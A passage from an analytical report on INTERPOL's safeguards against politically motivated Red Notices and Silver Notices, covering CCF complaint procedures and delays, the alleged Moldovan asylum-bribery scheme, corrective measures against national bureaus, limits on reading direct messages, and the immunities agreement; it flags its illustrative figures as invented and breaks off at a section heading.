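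INTERPOL refused less than 13.7 per cent of new Red Notice requests. The rate would have been 2,462 / (15,548 + 2,462), or 13.7 per cent, if all 2,462 decisions had been refusals of such requests, but some concerned diffusions or old notices. By the same reasoning, INTERPOL refused at most about 2 per cent of Red Notice requests explicitly under Article 2 or Article 3.

None of this shows how many political requests the Task Force approved. The European Parliament's *Misuse of Interpol's Red Notices and impact on human rights* (2019) found that the reforms had significantly improved protection for individuals but that INTERPOL had yet to implement them fully. Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026) cites investigative reporting that INTERPOL kept approving a large majority of Russian requests after adding safeguards, and later removed many of them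 when people challenged them. Freedom House documented 11 incidents of politically motivated Red Notices or diffusions worldwide in 2025, but that count covers only cases that became public, so it is far too low to serve as an estimate.

### Why the sender's record matters

The figures in this example are invented, since nobody outside INTERPOL knows the real error rates. Suppose members send 20,000 requests in a year and 3 per cent are political. The review catches 80 per cent of the political requests and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the sound ones.

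There are then 600 political requests, of which the review catches 480 and lets 120 through. It also stops 194 of the 19,400 sound requests. (The match with the real number of Article 3 decisions is a coincidence.) The review wrongly stops only one sound request in a hundred, but sound requests are so much more common that they make up about 29 per cent of the requests it stops.

Suppose one member sent 1,000 of the 20,000 requests, and 35 per cent of its requests were political. The Task Force reviews this member's requests the same way it reviews every other member's.

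| | All members | The one member | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Political requests | 600 | 350 | 250 |
| Political requests caught | 480 | 280 | 200 |
| Political requests approved | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| Sound requests stopped (average) | 194 | 6.5 | 187.5 |

This member sends 5 per cent of the requests but accounts for 70 of the 120 political requests that are approved. Almost one in ten of its approved requests is political, compared with about one in 370 for the other members. A border officer who trusts every approved notice equally will trust this member's notices far too much.

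Extra checking therefore achieves far more when the Task Force focuses it on this member. Suppose a second, stricter review catches 80 per cent of the political requests that the first one missed, but wrongly stops 5 per cent of the sound requests it examines. If the Task Force applies it only to this member, staff read about 714 more requests, catch 56 political ones and stop 32 sound ones. If it applies the review to everyone else instead, staff read about 18,600 more requests, catch 40 political ones and stop 928 sound ones, some of which would concern real murderers and traffickers.

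The example probably makes the second review look more effective than it would be. The political requests that pass a first review are likely to be the best disguised, so a second reviewer might miss them too.

A sender's record is an imperfect guide, too. A bureau that disguises its political cases well will have a good record. A bureau that sends thousands of sound requests can pursue hundreds of dissidents and still have a low percentage of bad requests, so reviewers need to look at the number as well as the percentage. A record can also go out of date quickly after a coup or a disputed election, which is why the Task Force's regional knowledge remains useful.

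INTERPOL already takes some account of the sender. Delle Donne describes a group within the Task Force that looks for high or repeated rates of non-compliance and can help place a bureau under closer supervision. Singling out a bureau is a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one, because the data rules contain a presumption of good faith and the members are formally equal. INTERPOL told Tatlow that it keeps such measures confidential partly to avoid "potential politicization". But reviewers can use a bureau's record, without publishing it, to decide how closely to read its requests.

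### The Silver Notice

According to Red Notice Monitor's *Silver Notices one year on*, a Silver Notice is meant to identify the proceeds of crime so that national authorities can freeze and recover them. The notice does not itself freeze or confiscate anything.

According to INTERPOL, its General Assembly approved the idea of a pilot in 2023 and asked a group of experts on asset recovery to design the safeguards. INTERPOL published the first notice in January 2025 at the request of Italian financial police in Palermo. The 52 countries then taking part split a limit of 500 requests equally, so each had fewer than ten. INTERPOL also kept the notices off its public website.

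The General Assembly made the Silver Notice permanent in late 2026, by which time the pilot had grown to 81 countries. Interpol says it is the first new notice colour in more than twenty years. *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026), a Hong Kong press release on LiveNews.co.nz, reports more than 300 Silver Notices and diffusions during the pilot, concerning assets worth US$2.5 billion.

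INTERPOL argues for the notice on the grounds that organised criminals move their profits across borders and police need a standard way to trace the money. Speed matters because the money may move again. The Basel Institute on Governance's *INTERPOL Silver Notices* argues that wider participation makes authorities more likely to find and preserve assets in time. According to Red Notice Monitor, countries have exchanged more than 2,500 responses and traced or identified over US$40 million. That is useful for a new tool, but it is under 2 per cent of the US$2.2 billion that INTERPOL's *Silver Notice* says countries were seeking, and tracing money is only the first step towards recovering it.

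Kingsley Napley's *INTERPOL launches Silver Notices* reports that INTERPOL promised to review every request in the pilot for compliance with its rules, including the ban on political activity. The requesting country must also supply "sufficient judicial data" about the crime and evidence that links it to the assets. These safeguards partly answer Ben Keith's objection that the notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice. But the law firm Macfarlanes points out, in Mondaq's *Interpol launches Silver Notices and framework targeting the proceeds of crime*, that they mostly repeat rules INTERPOL already had, and that INTERPOL can verify evidence of a violent crime more easily than evidence of fraud. The new notice is aimed at financial accusations, which reviewers find hardest to test and which governments already favour when they disguise political cases.

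The timing of the check may also be worse for the Silver Notice. *Compliance and review* makes exceptions to its general rule only for Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions. If that rule applies to the Silver Notice, members can see one before the Task Force has finished checking it.

Keith makes a stronger case about what happens after a notice circulates. He told Tatlow that a search for assets can lead banks to freeze or close a person's accounts immediately, while getting the notice removed may take months or years, with no faster procedure for these cases. Someone arrested on a Red Notice will usually see a judge fairly soon, but someone whose bank closes an account may not learn that a notice exists, and keeping notices off the public website makes it harder to find out. Keith was making a prediction, though, and gave no example of a government that had already misused a Silver Notice.

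The pilot tested the review with a light workload. Its 300 or so requests came to about three a week, few enough for staff to examine each one closely. Worldwide use could bring many more, and the Task Force would have to check them alongside a growing number of Red Notices.

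## Removing an entry after it has spread

Suppose the Task Force approves the Red Notice for the former deputy mayor, and police around the world can see it. To get it deleted, the deputy mayor has to apply to the CCF, INTERPOL's complaints commission. The CCF considered requests from five people at its 1986 session. According to Red Notice Law Journal (2026), it received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, up from 975 in 2017 and more than in any earlier year.

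A new Statute, in force since 2017, made the CCF more like a court. One chamber now supervises and advises on INTERPOL's handling of personal data, while a Requests Chamber of five lawyers decides individual cases. The Statute also sets deadlines for the CCF and requires it to give reasons for its decisions, which bind INTERPOL. Member countries nominate the commissioners and the General Assembly elects them, so the governments whose requests the CCF reviews also choose its members. A commissioner must withdraw from cases involving their own country.

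### Applying to the CCF

The deputy mayor may not know that the notice exists. An applicant can ask the CCF whether INTERPOL holds data on them (an access request), ask it to remove the data (a deletion request), or do both at once. Reynolds (2026) reports in *CCF launches new online portal* that the CCF has accepted requests only through that portal since 26 March 2026.

The CCF has one month to decide whether a request is admissible. It then has four months to answer an access request or nine months to decide on deletion, though it can extend these limits in exceptional cases. Someone who waits for an answer on access before requesting deletion could spend 15 months on the process even if the CCF met every deadline.

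The Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) often misses its deadlines. Bromund's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL’s CCF* cites the CCF's own 2024 annual report as evidence of serious delays. The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), which represents defence lawyers, says the CCF commonly takes longer than nine months to handle deletion requests. ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL’s Systems* (2026) quotes the CCF as attributing the delays to limited resources, a growing caseload and a frequent need for more information from the parties. A bureau that wants to keep a bad notice in circulation has a reason to answer slowly, and the published rules don't make clear what happens if it does.

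Some people are afraid to apply because the bureau might learn of the request and their government might retaliate against relatives or press the host country to refuse them asylum. Under amendments adopted in 2025, the CCF must pass the information in an admissible request to the General Secretariat, which then has 45 days to tell the CCF whether it is processing data about the applicant. INTERPOL's *About the CCF* says that only authorised staff may see what the CCF sends. But national governments second some of the staff in Lyon, and the ECBA wants INTERPOL to publish who is authorised and how it prevents leaks.

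If there is a notice, the CCF questions the bureau. It does not tell the deputy mayor what it asked, and it does not pass on the bureau's reply, even when the bureau has no objection. The deputy mayor usually gets 30 days to make final comments before the CCF considers the case, but sees a summary of the reply only in the decision.

Suppose the bureau told the CCF that the deputy mayor had signed a contract, and the deputy mayor could prove that someone else signed it. Once the CCF has decided, the only remedy is to ask it to revise its decision because of a new fact, within six months of discovering that fact. In 2022, 15 per cent of the applications the CCF received were for revision, which the ECBA attributes partly to late disclosure. The UN Human Rights Committee, by contrast, forwards each side's submissions to the other before it decides, although its procedure is also slow.

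A bureau may also ask the CCF to keep part of its evidence secret. If the bureau gives no good reason, the CCF still won't disclose the material, but it may count the lack of one against the bureau.

The CCF can block access to an entry while it considers a complaint, which is probably the most useful protection it offers during a long case. People who expect a notice have sometimes asked for a block in advance, and the ECBA says INTERPOL often used to hold back the incoming data until the CCF had decided. Since the 2025 amendments, the General Secretariat finishes its own review first. The CCF can still order a temporary block during that review, but its website doesn't mention this.

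### What the CCF decides

In 2021, the CCF dealt with 478 admissible complaints from people who were in INTERPOL's files, according to its *Activity Report of the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL’s Files* for that year.

| Outcome in 2021 | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CCF found that the data broke the rules | 296 | 62% |
| CCF found that the data complied, in 20 cases after an update | 133 | 28% |
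| General Secretariat or bureau deleted the data before a decision | 49 | 10% |

About 72 per cent of these complaints ended with INTERPOL removing the entry. People with a strong case and a good lawyer are more likely to complain, so this rate cannot be applied to all entries. In 50 of the cases, INTERPOL deleted the data because the bureau had not answered any of the CCF's questions. The CCF also blocked data as a precaution in 311 complaints. The 322 known removals do not give a comparable rate for 2024, because the 2,586 applications include many access requests.

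The CCF publishes excerpts from a small number of decisions. Its *Table of decision excerpts* lists 65, 20 of them tagged for political character or Article 3. The CCF found a breach of the rules in 12 of those 20 and let the other eight entries stand, three of them after an update. The CCF chooses which excerpts to publish, so these proportions may not match its full caseload.

An allegation of political motive is not enough to get a notice removed. Decisions 2024-02 and 2023-04 both concerned Red Notices and raised questions about politics and the description of the alleged crimes. The CCF rejected the first notice, in a case that also raised due process and human rights issues, and upheld the second. In the Pestrikov and Tajik family cases, it had looked for specific acts by the accused person and found the bureaus' accounts too vague. This approach lets the CCF remove a doubtful notice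 without proving a government's motive.

In Decision 2018-18, the CCF upheld a diffusion even though a bureau had restricted access to information about it. The CCF reasoned that the applicant's access to the national criminal file partly made up for the restriction. The ECBA objects that an applicant can't learn from that file what the bureau has told the CCF. The objection seems right, since the bureau may add new facts or arguments in its reply.

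Refugee status carries much more weight. The ECBA quotes an excerpt in which the CCF considered a refugee who had since become a citizen of the host country. The CCF held that the main question was whether the original danger had substantially changed. If it had not, a notice seeking the person's return to their country of origin would generally still break the rules. A former refugee therefore does not automatically lose protection by taking a new nationality, although INTERPOL's written refugee policy doesn't say so explicitly.

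The CCF may delete an entry if a court refused extradition because of a risk to the person's human rights, but it usually won't if the court refused because the two countries have no extradition treaty. A third country might have one.

### What remains after deletion

The CCF's decision binds INTERPOL, but it does not cancel the arrest warrant in the requesting country. When a notice is deleted for breaking INTERPOL's constitution, the General Secretariat normally tells the bureaus not to cooperate on the case through INTERPOL and asks them to update their national databases. Each bureau then has to find its own copies and pass the correction to any border force or immigration office that received the original.

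According to the ECBA, INTERPOL's rules only imply that bureaus must delete their copies, and nobody systematically checks that they do. Some people have found their names still active in national databases after INTERPOL deleted the entry, and police have detained some of them. A traveller often has no way to find the outdated copy in advance. A letter from the CCF may help at the border, but only if the officer recognises it and has time to check.

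Banks and visa offices are harder to reach. INTERPOL publishes extracts of some Red Notices online, and a company that screens customers for banks may have copied one. A message to police bureaus will not correct that company's files. A bank may already have closed the person's account, and it has no obligation to INTERPOL to reopen it.

A formal finding that the notice broke the rules could help persuade a bank. But if the bureau withdraws the notice before the CCF decides, the CCF declines to rule on whether the notice was lawful. A bureau that expects to lose can therefore avoid an adverse decision by withdrawing early. The applicant gets the notice deleted, but no formal finding that INTERPOL should never have published it.

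The requesting country can also try again after a deletion. The CCF reported in 2021 that some bureaus had sent new requests for people whose data INTERPOL had already deleted, using a different spelling of the name. The ECBA has also seen bureaus make new allegations or pursue the person's relatives. The General Secretariat may refer a new request to the CCF, but the ECBA says it is unclear when the Secretariat will do so. Comparing names alone would miss many of these requests, especially when a bureau transliterates a name from another alphabet or accuses a relative.

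### The receiving country's own law

The harm a Red Notice does depends partly on the country that receives it. Some countries treat an active notice as sufficient grounds for arrest. Others require a basis for arrest in their own law, which gives a judge or prosecutor a chance to stop a bad request that INTERPOL missed.

The United States is in the second group. Under Justice Department policy, a Red Notice alone does not justify an arrest, because it does not meet the requirements of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. Officers need a US warrant, usually issued after the other country has made a request under an extradition treaty.

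Congress added another safeguard in December 2021 with the Transnational Repression Accountability and Prevention Act, part of that year's defence bill. The law forbids US agencies to extradite anyone based solely on a Red Notice or diffusion. It also directs the government to press for reform at INTERPOL and report to Congress on abuse. The ban probably changes little in practice, since US courts already required more than a notice for extradition. The bigger gap is in immigration cases, where an officer can cite a notice to justify detaining or deporting someone without starting an extradition case.

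Britain varies its arrest rules according to which country sends the request. Under the Extradition (Provisional Arrest) Act 2020, police can arrest someone without a warrant if the National Crime Agency has certified the request. This power covers only serious offences and requests from listed countries, originally Australia, Canada, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Police ordinarily need a warrant to act on requests from countries outside these fast-track arrangements. A receiving country can therefore give less weight to unreliable senders.

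But one country's decision rarely protects a person in another. If a Spanish court refused to extradite the deputy mayor, INTERPOL would often just add a note to the file, and Italian police could still arrest the deputy mayor. The Court of Justice has held that even within the European Union, one member's refusal to extradite does not generally bind the others. It has also held that CCF decisions do not bind national courts, although judges may take them into account. Refugee status offers more protection within the EU, because while it remains in force, another member country cannot extradite the person to the country they fled.

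### The Moldovan case

INTERPOL's protections for asylum seekers also gave criminals an opportunity. According to the Anticorruption Prosecutor's Office's *New details in the Interpol investigation* (2025), at least 28 fugitives got their Red Notices blocked through a bribery scheme in Moldova between August 2022 and June 2024. The prosecutors allege that Moldova's migration service falsely confirmed that the fugitives, who had never been to Moldova, had applied for asylum. The police department responsible for international cooperation then passed the false information to INTERPOL.

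The prosecutors say bank records from the United Arab Emirates show deposits of more than €7 million for a company created for the scheme. They also describe payments between the wives of two alleged members and two cars given as bribes.

One of the fugitives was wanted in France over three tonnes of cocaine shipped to Marseille. Disclose's *Moldovan affair* reports that CCF staff noticed something odd about his Moldovan asylum claim in late December 2022, but the CCF still blocked the French notice on 3 January 2023. French police asked why on 9 January, 27 January and 3 February, and the CCF eventually replied that it could not tell them.

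Staff then found the same consulting firm behind other complaints. It claimed to represent twenty applicants, including Chinese nationals and Russian oligarchs, and the CCF suspected its involvement in six more cases. No single asylum certificate would have revealed this pattern, which became visible only when someone compared files from different countries.

Much of the attention has focused on Vitalie Pîrlog, a former Moldovan justice minister who chaired the CCF during its first term under the new Statute, which ended in 2021. French authorities have charged him with offences including organised bribery of a foreign official, and he is presumed innocent. The United Arab Emirates arrested him in June 2025 and sent him to France in July. The alleged scheme began after that term ended, so he is accused of exploiting his knowledge of the system, not of deciding these cases as chair. IPN's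 *Bloomberg* (2024), an early news report on the affair, now carries a disclaimer calling the allegations against him unfounded.

The Moldovan case has weakened in some respects since the prosecutors set it out. *Dosarul „INTERPOL”* (Rosca, 2026) reports that, as of 23 October 2026, the case was still under investigation, with no trial. Five people remained accused, including the lawyer Oleg Mîța, the former head of the police cooperation department, Viorel Țentiu, and Pîrlog, who was in custody in France. Their lawyers say they are innocent. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against the former head of the migration service and cleared six of the seven suspended employees of the INTERPOL bureau. These decisions make it less certain who produced the false asylum papers, but they do not show that the papers were genuine.

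CCF staff found the suspicious pattern, but French prosecutors opened their investigation only in August 2023, eight months after the first suspicions. The Moldovan prosecutors believe the scheme continued until the police searches of June 2024. INTERPOL says its safeguards worked. In a statement reported by La Nación's *Exministro de Justicia de Moldavia, investigado en París por sospechas de corrupción*, it said it had detected a "small number of cases", taken immediate internal measures and reported the matter to France.

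The alleged scheme relied on the same trust as an abusive Red Notice. INTERPOL accepted a national bureau's word about a person's asylum status, just as it often has to accept a bureau's word about a crime. A temporary block was enough to let the fugitives travel, even if they didn't win their cases, and the CCF grants blocks quickly because a genuine refugee could suffer serious harm while waiting.

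### The ECBA's proposals

The ECBA's recommendations would make the procedure easier for applicants to use and harder for bureaus to ignore. The ECBA's members represent these applicants, so they see more wrongful notices than fraudulent complaints. INTERPOL's current rules and practice are the clearest evidence of its own position.

| ECBA proposal | INTERPOL's current position |
|---|---|
| Show applicants the bureau's reply before the decision | Applicants see a summary in the decision |
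| Require bureaus to confirm that they have deleted their copies | No explicit duty and no systematic check |
| Send every new request about a previously cleared person to the CCF | The General Secretariat reviews it and refers some cases |
| Study the creation of an appeal body | The same chamber can revise its decision if new facts emerge |
| Create a compensation fund for victims | The CCF treats deletion as sufficient |

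Showing applicants the reply would take little extra work when the bureau has no objection, since they eventually get a summary of it. It might even save work by reducing applications for revision. Confirming deletions would be a larger task. With 322 removals a year and 195 other members, INTERPOL would have to track about 63,000 confirmations annually, although software could handle most of them.

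The compensation fund would charge a bureau more if a certain percentage of its data broke the rules. That could deter careless bureaus, though a bureau with enough sound requests could stay below the threshold.

INTERPOL has its own reason to improve the CCF. Courts in France and the United States have so far rejected lawsuits over its data because it has legal immunity. But French judges can set aside an international organisation's immunity if a claimant has no adequate remedy elsewhere, and two such cases were pending when the ECBA published its report in February 2026. The ECBA thinks INTERPOL is at high risk of losing. INTERPOL is meanwhile seeking a new agreement on its privileges and immunities. *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) argues that the agreement would make it easier for autocratic governments to persecute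 people who have fled abroad.

The most difficult proposal concerns asylum seekers. INTERPOL can already block a notice while an asylum claim is pending, but it decides case by case. The ECBA wants the refugee policy to provide for a block explicitly. It argues that people become refugees when they meet the legal definition, not when an official recognises them, so a notice that circulates before recognition may help the government they are fleeing.

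The argument for an automatic block is strong, but such a block would also have made the alleged Moldovan scheme easier. INTERPOL could reduce that risk by blocking the notice at once and then checking whether the applicant had entered the country. The evidence would have to come from a source other than the agencies that confirmed the asylum claim, such as an airline or another country's border records. In July 2026, INTERPOL invited outside comments on a further review of the CCF's Statute (*Call for contributions from Civil Society*, 2026).

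## Restraining a member that keeps breaking the rules

A bureau whose bad request is refused can still send another. INTERPOL's data rules therefore let the General Secretariat take "corrective measures" against bureaus as well as their entries.

### From a single record to a whole bureau

| Target | What INTERPOL may do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| A record | Question the bureau, then correct or delete the data | 128 |
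| A user | Ask the bureau to suspend or withdraw the person's access, or do so itself | 130 |
| A bureau | Correct its errors, supervise its data processing for up to three months, suspend its users' access or send an assessment team | 131 |
| A bureau, long term | Suspend its right to record data, search databases or download from them, if the Executive Committee agrees | 131 |

Article 131 does not define "long-term". Magri, Bromund and Grossman, in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL*, take the term to mean more than three months. Article 131's list of rights that need the committee's decision does not mention the right to send messages.

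INTERPOL keeps a register of who recorded, changed or searched for data, with the user's identifier, the bureau and the date. Officials can use this form of provenance to decide whom to restrict. It lets the General Secretariat suspend one careless officer without cutting off a whole country, but it cannot show whether an accusation is true.

Just Security's *As Interpol Gets New Secretary General* describes six of the countries with votes on the 13-member Executive Committee in 2024 as known abusers of INTERPOL: Turkey, China, Egypt, India, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The committee's membership has changed since then, but a proposal to suspend a bureau could still go to members from countries that fear the same treatment.

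Under Article 135, one member's bureau can also open a dispute about another's data. The General Assembly made this procedure more formal in 2024. Bromund and Grossman know of only one Red Notice dispute that has gone through it. It concerned Akezhan Kazhegeldin, a former prime minister of Kazakhstan, and ended in 2002 when the General Assembly voted to authorise the notice.

### Why INTERPOL does not call them sanctions

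After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain and the United States campaigned for INTERPOL to suspend it. INTERPOL replied that it had no mandate to punish members and that its constitution did not provide for suspending or excluding them. In 2025 it told a UK parliamentary committee that corrective measures are meant "to guide a member country towards improving its performance".

Just Security considers the 2022 reply technically correct but misleading, because the data rules do provide for suspension. Those rules govern members' use of the databases, while membership itself falls under the constitution. INTERPOL could therefore stop Russia from recording or searching for data while Russia remained a member.

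Treating the measures as help lets a government accept an assessment team without admitting wrongdoing, and many bad requests probably do come from undertrained staff. But Magri and colleagues argue that this approach treats deliberate abuse as ignorance. They cite Russia's repeated attempts to use INTERPOL against William Browder, an investor who fell out with the Russian government. Training would not have helped, since the officials presumably knew what they were doing.

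### What happened to the countries under measures

Jürgen Stock, then Secretary General, told the European Parliament in December 2022 that five countries were under corrective measures. By April 2025 there were six, according to a leaked memo that Disclose reported. They included Russia, Belarus and Syria.

In October 2021, INTERPOL announced that it had lifted its measures on Syria, the first time it had publicly acknowledged imposing any. It is unclear when or why it imposed new ones. The Assad government fell four months before April 2025, so the later measures may not concern the same officials.

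INTERPOL imposed measures on Russia in March 2022 and later extended them to Russian officers' messages. The measures lasted far longer than the three months that Article 131 allows for supervision, so INTERPOL must have renewed them or relied on the Executive Committee's endorsement of them. Accounts differ on whether INTERPOL has since lifted the measures or only eased them, and it does not publish how long such measures last.

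INTERPOL has never announced general supervision of Turkey's bureau, as it did for Russia's. It did ban Turkey from using the passport database, but new entries still got in, and such a ban is of little use if the software continues to accept them.

### The bureau whose bad requests disappeared

INTERPOL's best evidence that corrective measures work concerns a country it has not named. In July 2025 one of its legal officials told an American Bar Association webinar that 30 to 40 per cent of the notices from one country's bureau over six months were non-compliant. Many of them targeted activists and critics. After corrective measures and monitoring, the rate reportedly fell to zero within two years. INTERPOL also told the UK Parliament that non-compliant requests from one country, possibly the same one, fell "to practically zero" within a year.

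The rate counts only requests that INTERPOL sees and judges to be bad, so it could fall for several reasons. Suppose a bureau sends 200 requests in six months, and 70 of them (35 per cent) are attempts to pursue dissidents. INTERPOL catches all 70 and begins monitoring the bureau. Two years later, the recorded rate is zero. The table shows what might have happened. All the figures are invented.

| What changed | Requests INTERPOL sees | Recorded rate | Dissidents still pursued |
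|---|---|---|---|
| Officials accept the rules and stop | 130 | 0% | 0 |
| Officials stop only while INTERPOL is watching | 130 | 0% | 0, until monitoring ends |
| Officials switch to direct messages | 130 | 0% | 70 |
| Officials disguise the charges well enough to pass review | 200 | 0% | 70 |

INTERPOL could tell these apart by checking whether the rate stayed low after monitoring ended, whether the bureau sent more messages about named people, and whether complaints to the CCF from that country's exiles fell. It has not published any of this information.

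The bureau's formal requests probably did improve. Reviewers were presumably reading them more closely, which makes abuse harder to disguise. Still, a rate of exactly zero is surprising, because even honest bureaus make paperwork mistakes. It is much less certain that the government left its critics alone. Its officials could have switched to direct messages, as Russian officers did while under measures.

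### Direct messages after Glasgow and Marrakech

INTERPOL's members have since made messages harder to check. In November 2024, the General Assembly met in Glasgow and amended Article 22 of the data rules to limit the General Secretariat's access to messages. EJIL: Talk! notes that this limit overrides the General Secretariat's general duty to manage data, a duty that includes spot checks.

A year later in Marrakech, the General Assembly placed a similar limit on the CCF. According to Bromund, Magri and Grossman's *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, the CCF may read messages only if it becomes aware of a potential violation or a recipient authorises it.

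Members approved both changes by wide margins, voting 120 to 13 with 5 abstentions in Glasgow (INTERPOL, 2024) and 127 to 0 with 2 abstentions in Marrakech (INTERPOL, 2025). Both votes covered packages of amendments, so they do not show what members thought about messages in particular. The resolutions give only general reasons, such as keeping the rules effective and up to date.

There is a reasonable case for the limits, since two police forces planning a raid or protecting an informant want as few readers as possible, and nobody could read tens of millions of messages a year. But officials doing spot checks need to read only a sample, and a bureau that knows its messages might be included has a reason to be careful.

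Suppose the Task Force refuses the Red Notice for the former deputy mayor because the case is political. The bureau then writes directly to police in the country where the deputy mayor lives and asks for an arrest on the same embezzlement charge. It does not mention the refusal or send a copy to INTERPOL's headquarters in Lyon. Article 9 requires the bureau to check that its own message follows the rules, but nobody else checks it. The officers who receive the message may not know that INTERPOL refused the notice.

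If the deputy mayor asked the CCF whether INTERPOL holds any data, the CCF would find no notice, and the message would not be in INTERPOL's police databases. Because the deputy mayor doesn't know about the message, they cannot alert the CCF to a breach or ask a recipient for permission. The safeguard therefore depends mostly on the receiving bureau reporting the request to Lyon, and a bureau willing to help the sender is unlikely to do that.

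The Glasgow amendment still allows corrective measures once the General Secretariat knows of a potential breach. Officials might argue that Russia's record already gives them grounds to read its messages. The limits are therefore most useful to a bureau that INTERPOL has not yet caught breaking the rules. (Secure aggregation creates a similar problem in federated learning, because it hides each member's update from the server.) It is unclear how often INTERPOL read messages before 2024, so the loss of protection is hard to measure.

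INTERPOL might recover some of that protection without having staff read ordinary correspondence. Article 125 already lets it keep data on deleted entries to prevent officials from processing them again. Software could compare names in messages with a list of refused and deleted cases, and alert a reviewer only when it finds a match. This check would make the simplest form of evasion harder, but a bureau could still get around it by changing a spelling, and members would probably have to amend the Glasgow rule to allow the check.

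The Marrakech package also treats applicants and governments unequally. The CCF can now dismiss an applicant's request on the grounds of "serious abuse of its proceedings". If a government threatens an applicant, the CCF can report the threat to INTERPOL, but Bromund and colleagues point out that the new rules specify no sanction for that government.

### Should INTERPOL name the countries?

INTERPOL regards confidentiality as a condition of police cooperation. The General Assembly's resolution *Balancing the concepts of confidentiality and transparency* (2025) justifies confidentiality by the need to protect public order and national security, but accepts that information about governance typically needs less protection. Much of the dispute is about whether a bureau's disciplinary record counts as police or governance information. It seems closer to governance, since publishing that a bureau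 is under supervision would not identify a suspect or an investigation.

Red Notice Monitor welcomed the resolution in *2025 INTERPOL General Assembly closes with vital election outcome* but waited to see what INTERPOL would release. The early signs were poor, because INTERPOL did not publish the vote totals for the six Executive Committee elections held at the same meeting, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Wrapping up the 2025 INTERPOL General Assembly in Morocco*.

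Confidentiality has practical benefits. A government might accept an assessment team in private but refuse one after public criticism, and rival governments might campaign to get each other onto a published list. A simple list would also fail to distinguish a bureau with poorly trained staff from one that hunts dissidents.

Magri and colleagues want INTERPOL to publish a register of countries under measures and the restrictions on each. At a minimum, they want annual figures on the number of measures and how long they last. Secret penalties do little to deter other governments, which may never hear about them. A judge deciding an asylum or extradition case also has good reason to know whether the requesting country's bureau is under supervision.

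They also argue that the current practice is itself political. INTERPOL named Syria and Russia, whose conduct had already caused international outrage, but withheld the name of a bureau that had sent many notices against activists. It kept cooperating with both countries after naming them, which is evidence, though from only two cases, against the claim that naming a country ends cooperation.

Publicity has probably changed INTERPOL's behaviour before. In early 2024 *The New York Times* reported on the abuse of blue notices, and Bromund and Grossman say INTERPOL announced later that year that it would screen them in the same way as Red Notices. (INTERPOL's own compliance page does not reflect this change.)

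The case for a public register is stronger, provided it gives the reason for each measure. INTERPOL could then distinguish a training problem from repeated political requests. If members won't accept a public register, INTERPOL could still give the information to other bureaus and to courts that ask for it, since they have to decide whether to act on a request.

### The immunities agreement

Lawsuits are another source of pressure. In the 1970s INTERPOL circulated a blue notice that described Leon Steinberg, who lived in Florida, as a wanted criminal using the name Mark Moscowitz. Steinberg says he twice sent proof of the mistake before INTERPOL conceded in 1976 that he was not Moscowitz. He sued for defamation, and in 1982 a US appeals court held that he could. President Reagan gave INTERPOL immunity from such suits the following year.

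INTERPOL remained more exposed to legal claims elsewhere. In 2015 it paid a net €1.511 million to settle a case brought by Indonesian nationals over an Indonesian Red Notice. It then negotiated a change to its headquarters agreement with France that prevented similar cases from going to arbitration. By the end of 2016 it had also created the Task Force and adopted the new CCF Statute.

Bromund and Grossman conclude that fear of further lawsuits encouraged these reforms. The timing supports this conclusion, although they acknowledge other pressures, including Browder's 2015 book about Russia's attempts to use INTERPOL against him.

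In Marrakech in November 2025, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with 26 abstentions, to adopt a General Agreement on INTERPOL's privileges and immunities (INTERPOL, 2025). The agreement would protect INTERPOL from legal proceedings in the countries that join, with exceptions for waivers by INTERPOL, awards in contract disputes and some road accidents. Complaints about data would go to the CCF, which can order a deletion but cannot award damages.

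The agreement takes effect 30 days after the fifth country ratifies it. Thirteen countries had signed by June 2026, including Austria, Chile, Ghana, Serbia and Spain, but none had ratified it by 19 June.

INTERPOL's members justified the agreement by saying that the organisation's expanding operations would benefit from immunity in every member country. Without it, INTERPOL, which has 196 members, could face lawsuits under many different legal systems. The English barristers Stephen Bailey and Courtney Grafton call the agreement "a sensible next step" but warn against using immunity to avoid accountability. They point out that a court could still set the immunity aside if the CCF does not provide an effective remedy.

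Bromund and Grossman accept that courts could do this, but expect it to become harder, because a government that signs implicitly accepts the CCF as an effective remedy. They also worry that reformers inside INTERPOL would lose their best argument for change, which is that the organisation might otherwise lose in court.

How much the agreement would harm victims therefore depends partly on how well the CCF works. CCF officials are aware of this. ECBA (2025) quotes the CCF's chair as recalling the Secretary General's view that without an independent commission, "we would not still have red notices".

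However, the CCF is often slow. In 2024, 70 per cent of access requests took more than four months and 30 per cent of deletion requests took more than nine. In *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*, McHenry and Kamara (2025) expected worse delays in 2025 and some improvement in 2026, after the General Assembly had paid for more staff. They also said that the CCF cannot decide whether the facts either side presents are true. A person whose government has invented the evidence must therefore win on other grounds.

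The limits on reading messages may further weaken INTERPOL's legal position. If police arrest someone because of a message the CCF cannot see, a court may doubt that the CCF offered that person any remedy.

### Strasbourg and Hong Kong

European courts matter most here. Four countries that have signed the agreement (Andorra, Austria, Serbia and Spain) belong to the Council of Europe, which has a human rights court in Strasbourg.

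In June 2026 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly was considering a draft resolution on transnational repression. *Fighting back against transnational repression* (Kearns, Đorđević and colleagues, 2026) proposed an amendment that would have the Task Force review every Red Notice request before it circulates. INTERPOL already does this, so the amendment would have added more protection if it had covered diffusions or direct messages.

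INTERPOL's members ended their meeting in Hong Kong on 3 December 2026. The main resolutions listed by INTERPOL (2026) concern child victims, fugitives, and cybercrime and terrorism that use AI. LiveNews.co.nz also reports revised quality standards for National Central Bureaus. None of these is a decision on naming countries, access to messages or the immunities agreement, although INTERPOL's list might omit a smaller amendment. The revised standards could help a bureau that makes careless mistakes, but they will do little to stop one that follows the correct procedure to pursue a dissident, unless INTERPOL is also willing to suspend that bureau.

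## Watchlists shared outside INTERPOL

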